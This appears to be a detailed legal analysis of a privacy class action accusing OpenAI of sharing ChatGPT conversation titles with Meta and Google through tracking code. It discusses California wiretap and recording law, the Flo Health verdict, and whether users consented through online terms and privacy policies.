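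In May 2026, Farley and Saladrigas wrote that the courts had not settled on any bright-line rule, and no appeals court appears to have provided one since. The year's rulings against advertising companies offer little help with suppliers in the middle, because a data broker like OpenX, which lost a motion to dismiss in January, collects information to use it. Under either approach, it would have trouble arguing that it is only a tool, like a tape recorder.

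The capability test determines whether a supplier counts as an outsider, but leaves open whether the outsider read anything. In *Torres v. Prudential Financial Inc* (2025), which also involved ActiveProspect's software, Breyer found no reading in transit. The Ninth Circuit likewise distinguished in *Gutierrez* between being able to read messages and reading them. For now Couture can rely on her allegation that Meta and Google "immediately" view what they receive, but after discovery she would need evidence of it.

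### Applying the two approaches to the Meta Pixel

Meta looks like an outside listener under both approaches. The Pixel can help OpenAI reach its own users on Facebook, but Bursor & Fisher also allege that Meta can include ChatGPT users in groups that other companies target. FullStory did not use Noom's recordings in any comparable way.

Meta's standard contract for the Pixel supports this allegation. For years, its Business Tools Terms have allowed Meta to use the data it receives from websites to personalize the ads and other content it shows people, to improve its products, and for research. Meta promises not to let other advertisers target people based solely on one website's data, and to combine that data with other information before using it to improve ad delivery. These limits protect the website's owner from competitors, but Meta can still use the data for its own purposes.

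OpenAI could argue that Meta was working for it, because advertisers use the Pixel to run and measure their own campaigns. Eating Recovery Center used it to build audiences for its ads, according to Duane Morris. But a supplier can work for a customer and also use the customer's data for its own purposes, as ConverseNow allegedly did. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if it had negotiated a contract that barred Meta from using ChatGPT data for Meta's own purposes, but neither company has published such a contract.

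### Applying them to Google Analytics

Google Analytics is closer to *Graham*, because a website's owner installs it mainly to study visitors, much as Noom used FullStory. The complaint describes most of Google's features as services to the owner, such as sales reports and predictions of what customers will do. It also alleges that OpenAI sent Google the data for "marketing, advertising, and analytics purposes", which sound like OpenAI's own purposes.

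Google's standard terms let it keep and use the information that Analytics collects, subject to its privacy policy, but a separate setting determines whether Google may use a customer's data to improve its other products. Other settings connect Analytics to Google's advertising services. If OpenAI turned all of these settings off, a judge who follows *Graham* could find that Google was only processing statistics for OpenAI. Google's role would look more like Meta's if OpenAI turned them on.

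Two details in the complaint's recordings weaken the comparison with FullStory. PPC Land identified one request as a Google Ads conversion call, which suggests OpenAI was using more than Analytics. The hashed email address also has little use unless someone matches it to another record. According to Google's help page, as quoted by Bursor & Fisher, such details are "matched with other Google data" to make a customer's measurements more accurate. Although this matching serves the customer, Google does it using information it holds for itself.

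Under the capability test, Couture has a good chance of getting past a motion to dismiss on Google as well. *Ambriz* helps her because Lin was not satisfied by a promise that Google would not use the data without its customer's consent. A judge who reads capability as contractual permission would want to know which settings OpenAI chose, and Couture cannot find that out before discovery. If only Meta counts as an outsider, Count II can still continue, but only for the topics that went to Meta.

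### What OpenAI had to know or intend

The reading clause applies to someone who acts "willfully". The aiding clause doesn't specify a mental state, but it requires aiding or agreeing with someone "to unlawfully do" a forbidden act, which suggests more than accidental help. Bursor & Fisher allege that OpenAI "intended to help Meta and Google learn some meaning" of users' queries. This allegation is a conclusion, and Huff will look for facts that support it.

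One federal judge in Los Angeles took the test from ordinary California law on aiding a civil wrong. The plaintiff accused the grocery chain Kroger of helping its chatbot supplier, Emplifi, eavesdrop on visitors to Kroger's website. According to Crowell & Moring's *Appellate guidance needed on California chatbot litigation*, the judge required her to explain plausibly either how Kroger had breached its own duty to visitors or how it knew that Emplifi was breaching a duty to them. She then alleged that Kroger knew Emplifi was profiting from the conversations, not just archiving them "like a tape recorder".

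Couture could make a similar allegation with better evidence, because Meta openly advertises what it does with the Pixel's data. OpenAI almost certainly knew that Meta sells targeted advertising when it installed the code. But it may not have known that Meta would receive conversation titles, since Bekos and colleagues thought leaks of this kind were inadvertent.

Other facts suggest that OpenAI knew or should have known. Anthropic had configured the same code on Claude to block titles, so at least one competitor had noticed the problem. The complaint's recordings date from four weeks after David Noel sued Perplexity, and by then OpenAI also had good reason to check its own site. This argument is much weaker for 2025, when Couture says she was already using ChatGPT. It is also easier to show that OpenAI should have known than that it actually knew, but the judge in the Kroger case required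 actual knowledge for aiding another company's breach.

Meta's terms forbid websites from sending it health, financial or other sensitive information, and Google's forbid sending anything Google could recognize as identifying a person. These rules put OpenAI on notice that the code might pick up such information. But the rules also help Meta and Google argue that they did not willfully read what they had asked not to receive. If Meta and Google did not violate the reading clause, OpenAI did not aid a violation.

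That argument has worked for Google at least once. In *Doe I v. Google*, patients sued in the Northern District of California over Google code on health care providers' websites. The court described the code as available "in a copy-and-paste format" to any developer and noted the plaintiffs' claim that Google had violated its own policies. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint in July 2024, largely because Google had told website owners not to send it health information. Couture can partly distinguish the case because a question about the Super Bowl is not health information and Google's rules do not forbid collecting ordinary page titles.

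Illston inferred intent more readily in *Taylor* because ConverseNow had designed its system to capture and analyze calls, and she found it implausible that any interception was an accident. The Pixel and Google Analytics, by contrast, are general-purpose products whose designers were not thinking of chatbot conversations. Couture could argue that they were designed to report what people do on a website, which on ChatGPT means typing questions.

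### OpenAI's argument about ordinary technology

According to MLex, OpenAI objects that the suit treats "ubiquitous" technology as eavesdropping tools. OpenAI is right about how common the technology is, since millions of websites use the same code. Reading section 631 to cover that code would criminalize something companies have done openly for years. The rule of lenity gives OpenAI a legal basis for this objection.

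The argument also fits the *Graham* approach. If analytics code is a tool that a website uses to study its own visitors, Google was no more an eavesdropper than the maker of Ulrich's tape recorder. The argument helps OpenAI less with the Meta Pixel, since Meta's tracking is common partly because Meta finds the data so useful.

But section 631 has no general exception for common technology. Joan Clark listened on an extension telephone, which was among the most common devices in 1985. She relied on an exception in section 631(b) for equipment that people use under a telephone company's tariffs, the published terms of its service. Mosk rejected this argument because the tariffs did not mention using an extension to eavesdrop, and he did not treat that omission as permission. Three of the seven justices disagreed with him on this. Justice Otto Kaus objected that the majority's reading would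 make a criminal of someone who had violated no tariff. OpenAI is making a similar argument about companies that install a widely used tracker.

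## California section 632: recording a confidential conversation

Count III avoids the hardest part of Count II because section 632 does not require proof that anyone read a message in transit. It covers recording, so Couture's lawyers can argue that it doesn't matter whether a conversation title had already reached the user's browser when the tracking code copied it. But section 632 does require them to show that the conversation was confidential. They also have to explain why OpenAI is liable for recordings that, according to their own complaint, Meta and Google made.

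### The elements of the claim

California Penal Code *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to intentionally use "an electronic amplifying or recording device" to listen in on or record a confidential conversation unless everyone taking part has agreed.

| | Section 631, reading clause | Section 632 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Reading a message, or trying to read or learn its contents | Eavesdropping on a communication or recording it |
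| Timing | While the message is in transit, or is being sent from or received in California | No separate rule |
| Protected communications | Any message | Only confidential ones |
| Equipment | None required | An electronic amplifying or recording device |
| A party acting alone | Does not violate the clause | Can violate the section by secretly recording |
| Helping someone else | Section 631 has an aiding clause | Not mentioned |

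The difference for parties comes from *Warden v. Kahn*, which held that a person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation but can violate section 632 by recording it. If Ben secretly tapes a confidential call with Ana, he violates section 632 even though he was on the call.

### What makes a conversation confidential

A communication is confidential under section 632(c) if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party "desires it to be confined to the parties thereto". The definition excludes public gatherings, open government proceedings and any other situation where the parties "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded". In Count III, Bursor & Fisher quote only the first half of the definition, but they allege that users could not have expected Meta and Google to record them.

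California's appeals courts once disagreed about whether the subject of a conversation had to be secret for the conversation to count as confidential. The state's Supreme Court settled the question in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (Kennard, 2002). Honorine Flanagan had taped her husband's telephone calls with his son Michael without Michael's knowledge. The Court of Appeal asked whether Michael could reasonably expect that nobody would later repeat what he said. It found only two of the 27 calls confidential, because he had not proved what was said in the others.

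Justice Joyce Kennard, writing for a unanimous court, rejected that test. She held that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. She relied on the distinction in *Ribas* between someone repeating a conversation secondhand and an unannounced listener hearing it. Under her test, the conversation did not have to be about anything secret, so even the calls Michael had made only to get directions or confirm a meeting time could be confidential.

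Even the Super Bowl question could therefore be confidential, if the person who asked it reasonably believed that no outsider was recording the exchange.

### The presumption about internet messages

Courts have often presumed that internet messages are not confidential, because the recipient automatically gets a copy and can save, print or forward it.

One source of the presumption is *People v. Nakai* (2010), in which a man had sent sexual messages over Yahoo's chat service to a decoy posing as a young girl. The California Court of Appeal accepted that he wanted to keep the chats private but held that he could not reasonably expect them to stay private, partly because Yahoo had warned users that chats could be saved and shared. In 2013, Judge Lucy Koh applied similar reasoning when she dismissed a section 632 claim over Google's scanning of Gmail messages for advertising, but she let a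 section 631 claim proceed. Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled the same way on both claims in a 2014 case over Facebook's scanning of private messages.

The presumption is hard to reconcile with *Flanagan*. Kennard held that the risk of someone repeating a conversation secondhand does not make it less confidential, and a recipient who forwards an email is repeating it secondhand. A better reason for the presumption is that every recipient receives a copy, since the statute excludes communications that the parties expect someone may record. But nobody can deliver text without copying it, so on that reading almost nothing written online would be confidential.

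Plaintiffs can overcome the presumption. In *Brown v. Google*, Koh herself let a section 632 claim proceed for people who used private browsing, because Google's statements could have led them to believe it was not collecting their data.

### Whether a chatbot is different

Couture can argue that people have more reason to expect confidentiality on ChatGPT than in email. They ask ChatGPT about symptoms, debts and legal trouble when no other person appears to be present. The recipient of an email might forward it, but a ChatGPT user has no human correspondent who could do that. Couture's amended complaint adds OpenAI's publicity about health and money, which supports the idea that the company invites such questions.

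OpenAI has also stressed the privacy of ChatGPT conversations in another case. In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) objected to an order to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million conversations for their copyright suit, saying it "invades the privacy rights of millions of non-party ChatGPT users". Ten days earlier, OpenAI (2025) had argued in a letter that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, and that courts should treat ChatGPT logs the same way.

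Couture can quote these statements, but they probably don't prevent OpenAI from arguing that the conversations were not confidential under section 632. Courts usually hold a company to an earlier position only if that position won, and OpenAI lost when a judge upheld the order in January 2026. A conversation can also be private enough to deserve protection from a broad document request without meeting the statute's definition of confidential. The comparison with Gmail might even help OpenAI, since Koh had dismissed the section 632 claim over Gmail.

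Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* noted that OpenAI might have avoided the problem by collecting less data. OpenAI's users generally know that it keeps their chats, because ChatGPT lists old conversations beside the new one. This is a serious difficulty for Couture because, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a business does not violate section 632 if it tells callers at the start that it is recording them.

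But Couture is complaining about the tracking code, not the copy in her chat history. A user can expect ChatGPT to save her conversation without expecting an advertising company to eavesdrop on it. A federal judge accepted much the same argument in the case over Flo, the period-tracking app.

### The verdict against Meta in *Frasco v. Flo Health*

Between 2016 and 2019, new users of Flo had to answer a survey about their periods or pregnancies before they could use the app. The app included a Meta software kit, which serves much the same purpose in apps as the Pixel does on websites. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how the kit worked in his *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025).

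When a woman chose "I want to get pregnant" and tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded the question as R_CHOOSE_GOAL and her answer as GOAL:GET_PREGNANT. It then called Meta's code, which sent both to Meta. For the questions about her last period and the length of her cycle, Meta learned only whether she knew the answer, not the dates or numbers. Meta also received her age, device identifiers, and Flo's calculation of where she was in her cycle, with labels such as "after+fertility+window".

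The trial began on July 21, 2025. Google and the analytics company Flurry had already settled, and Flo settled during the trial, leaving only the section 632 claim against Meta. Donato had refused to certify a class for the section 631 claim, so the jury never considered it. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had intentionally used an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record the conversations. According to HIPAA Journal, they were also asked whether users expected that nobody was overhearing or recording them, and whether Meta had everyone's consent. After about three hours, they unanimously found that Meta had violated the law.

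Meta called the claims "simply false" and asked Donato to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. He refused in September 2025. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025) reported that the users' lawyers wanted the full statutory sum for every class member. As of early December 2026, no ruling on those damages or on an appeal appears to have been reported.

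The other companies' settlements total $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms that represented the users. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported that the judge would give the settlements final approval but had cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5 percent.

### How far the Flo ruling helps Couture

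Donato rejected Meta's argument that the survey answers were not confidential because users knew Flo was storing them. Section 632 excludes communications that people expect someone to record. Donato read that exclusion as referring to recording by outsiders, because it follows two examples of public events where nobody could expect confidentiality. Flo's users did not know that Meta was recording them.

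If Huff agrees, ChatGPT's saving of its users' chats will matter much less. She could disagree, because the statute does not specify who must do the recording, and the business in *Kearney* was a party to the calls. Donato also did not discuss the presumption about internet messages.

Flo's promises to its users made that case easier for the plaintiffs. One version of its privacy policy included the sentence "Third parties will not have access to our survey results." OpenAI argues that it tells users the opposite about their prompts in its own policies. Every woman in the Flo class had also answered the same intimate survey, while ChatGPT users ask about anything from football to cancer. Under *Flanagan*, the subject of a conversation matters less, but a judge who starts from the presumption that internet messages are not confidential may want evidence that the users' questions were sensitive.

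The ruling is more useful on machine-written titles. Meta said it had received only "secondhand repetitions", because Flo's code had turned each answer into a label and sent it in a separate message. Donato replied that the words did not have to match. He relied on *Gruber v. Yelp* (2020), in which Yelp had recorded only its salespeople's side of their calls. The California Court of Appeal held that section 632 still applied, because one side of a conversation can reveal the other person's words.

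Donato applied this reasoning to Flo's labels and to its calculations about users' cycles, which the plaintiffs' expert, Serge Egelman, called "the other half of the conversation". A ChatGPT title fits that description well, because OpenAI's system writes it in response to the user's question and sends it back to her. OpenAI could object that *Gruber* and the Flo ruling concerned recordings made in real time. If the tracking code sent a title when a user reopened an old chat, Couture would need to argue that reopening it started a new communication.

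### Tracking code as a recording device

Meta also argued that a device must be a physical object, which would exclude software. Donato disagreed, citing the legislature's concern in 1967 about "new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping. He added that even if Meta were right, a phone running Meta's code would qualify. The same reasoning would cover a computer running the Pixel or Google Analytics. In Count III, Bursor & Fisher call only the tracking technology a recording device, but they could easily add users' computers and phones, which they already list in the first two counts.

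Intent is harder to prove. The person using the equipment must want to record a confidential conversation, or know with substantial certainty that the equipment will record one. As the California Supreme Court explained in 1969, the law does not punish a birdwatcher who records birdsong and accidentally picks up two poachers talking.

Meta's contract with Flo prohibited sending health information, and Meta argued that this showed it had not wanted the data. But a Meta privacy manager testified that he had known of the risk as early as 2016, and Meta did not restrict such data until after the period covered by the lawsuit. Donato held that the jury could give Meta's conduct more weight than its contract. His ruling weakens any argument that Meta and Google cannot have intended to record ChatGPT topics because their rules forbid websites from sending sensitive data. The ruling does not show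 what OpenAI knew. If nobody at OpenAI realized that the code was collecting conversation titles, the company could compare itself to the birdwatcher, though the comparison would weaken once someone there found out.

### Whether OpenAI can be liable for the recording

The section 632 claim in *Frasco* was against Meta and Google. Flo faced different claims, including breach of contract and invasion of privacy. The plaintiff in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* likewise sued the AI supplier rather than Domino's. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* let her section 632 claim continue along with her section 631 claim. Couture, by contrast, has sued OpenAI, which is in the same position as Flo.

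The statutory wording favors OpenAI. Section 631's aiding clause covers only acts described in that section, and section 637.2 allows a suit against "the person who committed the violation". OpenAI can argue that the legislature knew how to make helpers liable and chose not to in section 632. Count III of the original complaint makes this argument easier because it alleges that Meta and Google did the recording and does not explain how OpenAI violated the section.

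Couture could instead rely on general California law about aiding a crime or a civil wrong, but she would have to show that OpenAI knew what Meta and Google were doing.

Her better option is to argue that OpenAI recorded the conversations itself. Section 632 applies to parties to a conversation, and she alleges that OpenAI chose and installed the code. If Ben attaches a recorder that sends every tape to an advertising company to his phone, he has used a recording device even if he never listens to the tapes.

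Meta made a version of this argument in its own defense, saying that Flo had "used" the code because Flo built it into the app and decided what to send. Donato held that the jury could find that Meta had used it, but he did not have to decide whether Flo had too. Section 632 does not limit a device to one user.

The allegation that Count III needs is in Count IV, where Bursor & Fisher accuse OpenAI of "using the Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics to record" users' information and communications. OpenAI would respond that its users knew it was recording them, and Couture would have to persuade Huff that knowing OpenAI saves a chat is different from knowing it makes a copy for Meta. If the amended Count III still describes only what Meta and Google did, Huff could dismiss it and let Couture add the allegation that OpenAI made the recordings.

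## Whether users agreed to the sharing

OpenAI's lead defense is that Couture agreed to the sharing she is suing over. MediaPost and MLex reported that its August motion relies on the terms and privacy policies of OpenAI, Facebook and Google.

If Huff accepts this defense, Couture loses on every count. Her CIPA claims require that users did not consent. Consent normally defeats an invasion of privacy claim too, because people can't reasonably expect privacy from something they have agreed to. Under the federal count, the exception for crimes and torts can apply even when a party has consented, but if users agreed to the sharing, Couture would have trouble naming a crime or tort that OpenAI meant to commit.

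To succeed, OpenAI has to show that users accepted its terms and that the terms describe what the tracking code did.

### How people accept terms online

A website's terms can bind someone who never opened them if the site made it clear that the terms existed and the person did something that showed agreement. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit about the suit that preceded Couture's, describes four kinds of online agreement that California courts recognize.

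| Kind | How the user accepts | How likely a court is to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | By using a website that links to its terms, usually in the footer | Least likely |
| Sign-in wrap | By signing up after a notice that this means accepting the terms | Depends heavily on the screen's design |
| Clickwrap | By clicking "I agree" near a link to the terms | Likely |
| Scrollwrap | By scrolling through the full terms and then clicking "I agree" | Most likely |

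The Ninth Circuit set out the test for the uncertain cases in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). The plaintiffs had visited websites that offered rewards such as free samples, and later sued over telemarketing calls. The defendants sought arbitration under the websites' terms. Judge Paul Watford wrote that a website must give "reasonably conspicuous notice" of its terms and the user must take an action that unambiguously shows agreement.

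The websites failed on both points. They put the notice in tiny gray type, surrounded by larger and brighter text, and did not make the links to the terms stand out. They also had a large "continue" button but did not tell users that clicking it meant accepting the terms.

In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the court applied the test strictly to a more ordinary website. Katherine Chabolla had signed up for a trial of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. She went through several screens that linked to the terms. One had a notice that she agreed by "signing up", but its button was labeled "Continue". The button on the last screen was labeled "Redeem now". Judge Salvador Mendoza held that ClassPass had not shown that she unambiguously agreed. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, warning that the decision would push websites toward clickwrap as the only safe choice.

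Companies can still enforce terms presented through a sign-in wrap. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit enforced Ticketmaster's terms because the company placed its notice, with bright blue links, right beside the buttons customers had to click.

### ChatGPT's screens

According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI argued in its July motion that Couture accepted the privacy policy when she created an account and when she entered prompts. The evidence for each kind of agreement is different.

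People can use ChatGPT without an account. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a line at the bottom of the homepage telling them that "by messaging ChatGPT" they "agree to our Terms and have read our Privacy Policy". This avoids the mismatch in *Chabolla*, because the notice names the exact act that counts as agreement. Whether people see the notice is a harder issue. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that someone can send a question without looking at it, and compares it to a browsewrap notice. That may be too pessimistic, because a line near a text box on an almost empty page is easier to notice than a link in a crowded footer. Huff would need to see the page as it looked when Couture used it, including the size and color of the text.

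California courts also consider whether someone in the user's situation would expect a continuing relationship governed by terms. A person who opens an account probably expects that, but someone asking a single question about the Super Bowl may not.

Under the wording, users "agree" to the Terms but only "have read" the privacy policy, where OpenAI describes its data sharing. OpenAI's Terms have also described the policy as an important document that is not part of them. Accepting the Terms is therefore not clearly the same as accepting the policy, which is another problem for OpenAI.

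OpenAI can answer that consent to an interception does not require a contract. For example, a caller consents by staying on the line after hearing that a business is recording the call. But this argument depends on what the person actually knew or must have understood. A notice clear enough to bind a user to a contract even if she ignored it may not prove that she knowingly accepted a wiretap.

OpenAI seems to have used similar wording for people who created an account, near the button that completes registration. Sign-up screens change often, so OpenAI would have to prove which one Couture saw. The original complaint does not mention an account. OpenAI calls her an "admitted user" of ChatGPT, but using the site does not show she saw a particular notice.

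A recent ruling on another chatbot helps Couture. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send a Grok user's proposed privacy class action to Texas, even though Grok's terms required it. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, the judge found that the platform, including its sign-up and chat screens, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms. The decision shows that a chatbot company can lose on notice even against users who registered, though it does not bind Huff, and ChatGPT's screens may be clearer.

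OpenAI has a further reason to want a finding that users accepted its Terms, since they contain an arbitration clause.

### What OpenAI told users in 2025 and 2026

Couture says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026, so more than one version of the privacy policy applied to her. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy*, dated June 27, 2025, also contains the company's disclosures for US residents. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* compared a US version saved in April 2026 with the version that replaced it on April 30.

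| Version | Outside companies that may receive personal data | Position on targeted advertising |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "Vendors and service providers", including web analytics services | OpenAI does not process personal data for it |
| Early April 2026 | The same, with "marketing service providers" added to the examples | Unchanged |
| April 30, 2026 | Service providers, plus marketing partners "who are not service providers" | OpenAI may share limited data for it, and users can opt out |

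OpenAI has a straightforward argument, based on the text of its June 2025 policy, that users agreed to the sharing. The policy listed prompts among the personal data OpenAI collects and said the company could disclose personal data to vendors and service providers. Its section for US residents also listed "Content", OpenAI's term for prompts and uploads, among the information those companies might receive. Anyone who read the policy carefully would have understood that prompts might be shared outside OpenAI.

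However, OpenAI said these companies would follow its instructions and use personal data "only in the course of performing their duties to us". It also denied sharing personal data for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising", which means targeting ads using what people do on different companies' websites. Couture accuses OpenAI of doing something close to this.

OpenAI wrote that denial using terms "as defined under state privacy laws", so it could argue that measuring its own ad campaigns fell outside those definitions. The argument would depend partly on how OpenAI had set up the Meta Pixel. An ordinary reader would probably take the denial to mean that OpenAI did not give her data to Meta for ads.

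On April 30, OpenAI removed the denial and disclosed that it shared "limited information" with marketing partners. It kept this wording in its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18. But it also told users by email that their conversations "are private and are not shared with marketing partners". Spokesperson Taya Christianson told WIRED that the company might share identifiers such as cookie IDs.

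OpenAI describes these identifiers in more detail on a help page about its marketing. It says social networks and advertising platforms may receive a cookie ID, an IP address, or a hashed email address or phone number, which they can match to people's accounts. They may also learn whether someone signed up for the free version or visited a page about a particular product. OpenAI repeats that they do not receive conversations. It therefore disclosed sharing some of the identifiers in Couture's complaint, but its statement about conversations contradicts her claim that it shared information revealing what she asked.

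WIRED found the marketing setting on by default in the two free accounts it tested, and off in two paid accounts. Leaving a default unchanged is weak evidence of consent, especially if the user did not know the setting existed. LeakyLM found that conversation titles went to Google even when users had rejected cookies, and rejecting cookies is evidence against consent.

### How an ordinary user would read the policies

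In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit explained how to read several disclosures together. The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser without turning on sync, a feature that stores browsing data in a Google account. Google disclosed in its general privacy policy that it collected information about people's activity on websites that used its services. But it told users in a separate Chrome notice that personal information stored by the browser would not go to Google unless they turned on sync.

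After a hearing of more than seven hours with expert witnesses, the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, concluded that Google received the data in the same way from any browser, so the general policy applied and users had consented to it. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the Ninth Circuit, reversed her decision. The issue was whether a reasonable user who read the various disclosures would think she was agreeing to the collection, not how the technology worked. Smith wrote that disclosures must "explicitly notify" users of the practice, and that consent covers only the particular conduct or substantially the same conduct.

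In June 2026, after the Chrome users' success, a judge largely refused to dismiss individual users' claims in what appears to be the same litigation, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*.

*Calhoun* makes OpenAI's general language about vendors less likely to settle the case. Huff would also have to consider the limit on what vendors could do, the denial about targeted advertising and, for chats after April 30, the promise that conversations were private. OpenAI could argue that *Calhoun* is different because Google had made a specific promise about Chrome that seemed to contradict its general policy, but the April 30 email is at least as specific. An earlier promise also helps Couture. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show ads in ChatGPT, it said conversations would remain "private from advertisers", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy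 policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026).

Someone who has just read that her conversations are private would hardly expect Meta to receive a summary of each one, even if, as OpenAI might argue, a title such as "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" is technically not a conversation.

### Whether Meta and Google are "vendors and service providers"

OpenAI's argument is stronger for the sharing with Google. The 2025 policy listed "web analytics services", which naturally describes Google Analytics, and counting a website's visitors is a service to the website. If OpenAI had turned off the settings that let Google use the data for itself, the policy would describe the arrangement fairly well. It would fit less well if OpenAI was also using Google Ads, as one of the recorded requests suggests.

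The 2025 list includes hosting companies, customer service vendors, email software and payment processors, but no category that clearly covers Meta, such as social networks or advertising platforms. The "marketing service providers" in the April 2026 version come closer to describing Meta, but OpenAI said such companies would use the data only to perform their duties to OpenAI, while Meta's standard terms let Meta use Pixel data for its own purposes.

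Suppose Ana tells Ben that his secretary may type up her letters. She has agreed to let the secretary read them, but not to let the secretary keep copies for his own business. OpenAI could respond that Ana consented to the reading, so the secretary's later misuse of the letters might breach a promise to her but would not make the reading a wiretap. Couture would cite the rule in *Calhoun* that consent covers only the particular conduct a person agreed to. The First Circuit similarly held in *Pharmatrak* that the drug companies' agreement to one kind of data collection did not extend to another.

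California's consumer privacy regulations also make it hard to call Meta a service provider. In their example, a clothing company hires a social media company to show its ads. The social media company can't act as a service provider if it uses a list of customers' email addresses to find those customers on its platform and advertise to them. A Custom Audience can work in much the same way. The regulations don't define consent under CIPA, and most ChatGPT users have never heard of them. But if OpenAI relies on a technical meaning of "service provider", the definition in these regulations weighs against it.

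Either label therefore creates a problem for OpenAI. If Meta was a service provider, OpenAI had told users that Meta would use their data only on OpenAI's behalf. If Meta was a marketing partner, the 2025 policy did not mention such partners, and OpenAI later told users that these partners did not receive conversations.

### Consent through Facebook and Google

Meta's and Google's policies may give OpenAI a better argument. If Couture had already agreed to let Meta collect data about her from other websites, Meta did not intercept that data without her consent, and OpenAI did not help it break the law.

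This argument succeeded in *Smith v. Facebook* (2018). Several Facebook users, who did not dispute that they had accepted Facebook's terms, sued after the company collected data about their visits to cancer and other health websites. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed. It found that a reasonable person reading the terms would understand that Facebook collected information from other websites and used it for advertising. The court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that health information needed more specific consent, partly because the pages were public and anyone might read them for many reasons.

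*Smith* is unpublished, so it does not bind Huff, but it is the best precedent for OpenAI's consent defense. It also helps explain why MLex's summary of the motion stresses that Couture admits using all three platforms.

Couture can distinguish *Smith* by pointing to what the code collected. The plaintiffs in *Smith* had opened public pages that looked the same to every visitor. A ChatGPT title summarizes something a particular person typed, and a question about chemotherapy is more likely than a visit to a cancer charity's homepage to concern the user personally.

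In 2022, Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California made a similar distinction in a case over the Meta Pixel on hospital websites. He thought Meta's general disclosures did not clearly tell patients that it would collect information from their dealings with their own hospitals. ChatGPT is not a hospital, so Couture falls somewhere between these two cases.

Meta also tells users in its policy that it requires partners to have the right to collect and share users' information before giving it to Meta. A user could reasonably take this to mean that a website would get her permission first. If so, OpenAI cannot use Meta's policy to show that users agreed to sharing that OpenAI's own policy does not cover.

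Google's explanation of what it receives from other websites gives two main examples, the page's URL and the visitor's IP address. The URL shows roughly what the visitor was reading on most websites, but on ChatGPT it is a string of random characters. The topic is instead in the page title, which the explanation doesn't mention. A user who had read the explanation could still be surprised that Google received the topic of her question.

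### Health and money questions

To counter the defense that users consented to the sharing, Couture's amended complaint cites OpenAI's publicity about health and money questions. OpenAI responds that its policies make no exception for either subject, according to Shopifreaks.

OpenAI is right that the policies contain no such exception, and *Smith* suggests that general consent can extend to sensitive subjects. Publicity about how many people ask health questions is also not a promise about who will receive those questions. In *Calhoun*, by contrast, Google had told Chrome users something specific about where their data would go.

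But the absence of an exception does not prove that users understood the rule. Under *Calhoun*, Huff must consider what a reasonable person would have thought she was agreeing to, which depends partly on how the company presents its product. If OpenAI has invited someone to ask about a lump or a debt, she would probably read "vendors and service providers" as the companies that keep ChatGPT running and be less likely to think of the company that chooses the ads in her Facebook feed.

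In January and June 2026, OpenAI published the two reports that Couture quotes. Neither could have influenced what she typed in 2025, and the June report came out after she sued. The denial about targeted advertising would help her more for the earlier period, but press accounts of the amended complaint do not mention whether she relies on it.

### Why consent must come first

Florentino Javier's case against Assurance IQ reached the Ninth Circuit over the timing of consent before Judge Breyer dismissed it. The software had already recorded Javier's answers when he clicked a "View My Quote" button, with a notice that clicking it meant accepting the privacy policy. The trial judge held that agreeing to the recording afterward was enough.

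In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), the Ninth Circuit predicted that the California Supreme Court would read section 631 as requiring consent before the interception. The opinion is unpublished, but its reasoning is hard to dispute, since people can't decide whether to speak in front of an eavesdropper they learn about later. The federal statute expressly requires "prior consent".

ChatGPT's homepage notice could satisfy this rule. A person without an account accepts the Terms by sending her first message, and OpenAI's system writes the conversation's title after that. The tracking code may report the visit as soon as the page opens, but there is no topic to send yet. An account holder would have accepted the Terms before starting her conversations.

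The rule matters more for the changes to the policy. OpenAI's April 30 disclosures cannot excuse earlier sharing, so they could apply to at most the last 13 days of Couture's use before she sued.

If a user reopened a 2025 chat in May 2026 and the code then sent the chat's title, OpenAI could argue that the user had already received the new policy. Couture's theory that the code intercepts OpenAI's reply, not the user's question, would help this argument, because the reply would be the page that OpenAI sent in May. OpenAI would still have to explain its statement that marketing partners did not receive conversations.

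### Who has to prove consent, and when

The Ninth Circuit held in *Calhoun* that the party relying on consent has to prove it. Couture's lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, take the same position in Count II, writing that a defendant "must show it had the consent of all parties". Who has the burden of proof is slightly less certain for the California claims, because sections 631 and 632 define the offense as acting without consent, and the state's standard jury instructions for section 632 require the plaintiff to prove lack of consent. This uncertainty matters little for now because Couture's lawyers deny consent in all four counts, and Judge Huff generally has to assume that factual allegations are true.

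To win on consent at this stage, OpenAI can rely only on the complaint and documents Huff may consider. Its policies are public, and she could accept that it published them on particular dates, but that would not prove that Couture saw a notice linking to them. In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the Ninth Circuit warned judges not to let defendants use outside documents to replace a plaintiff's account with their own.

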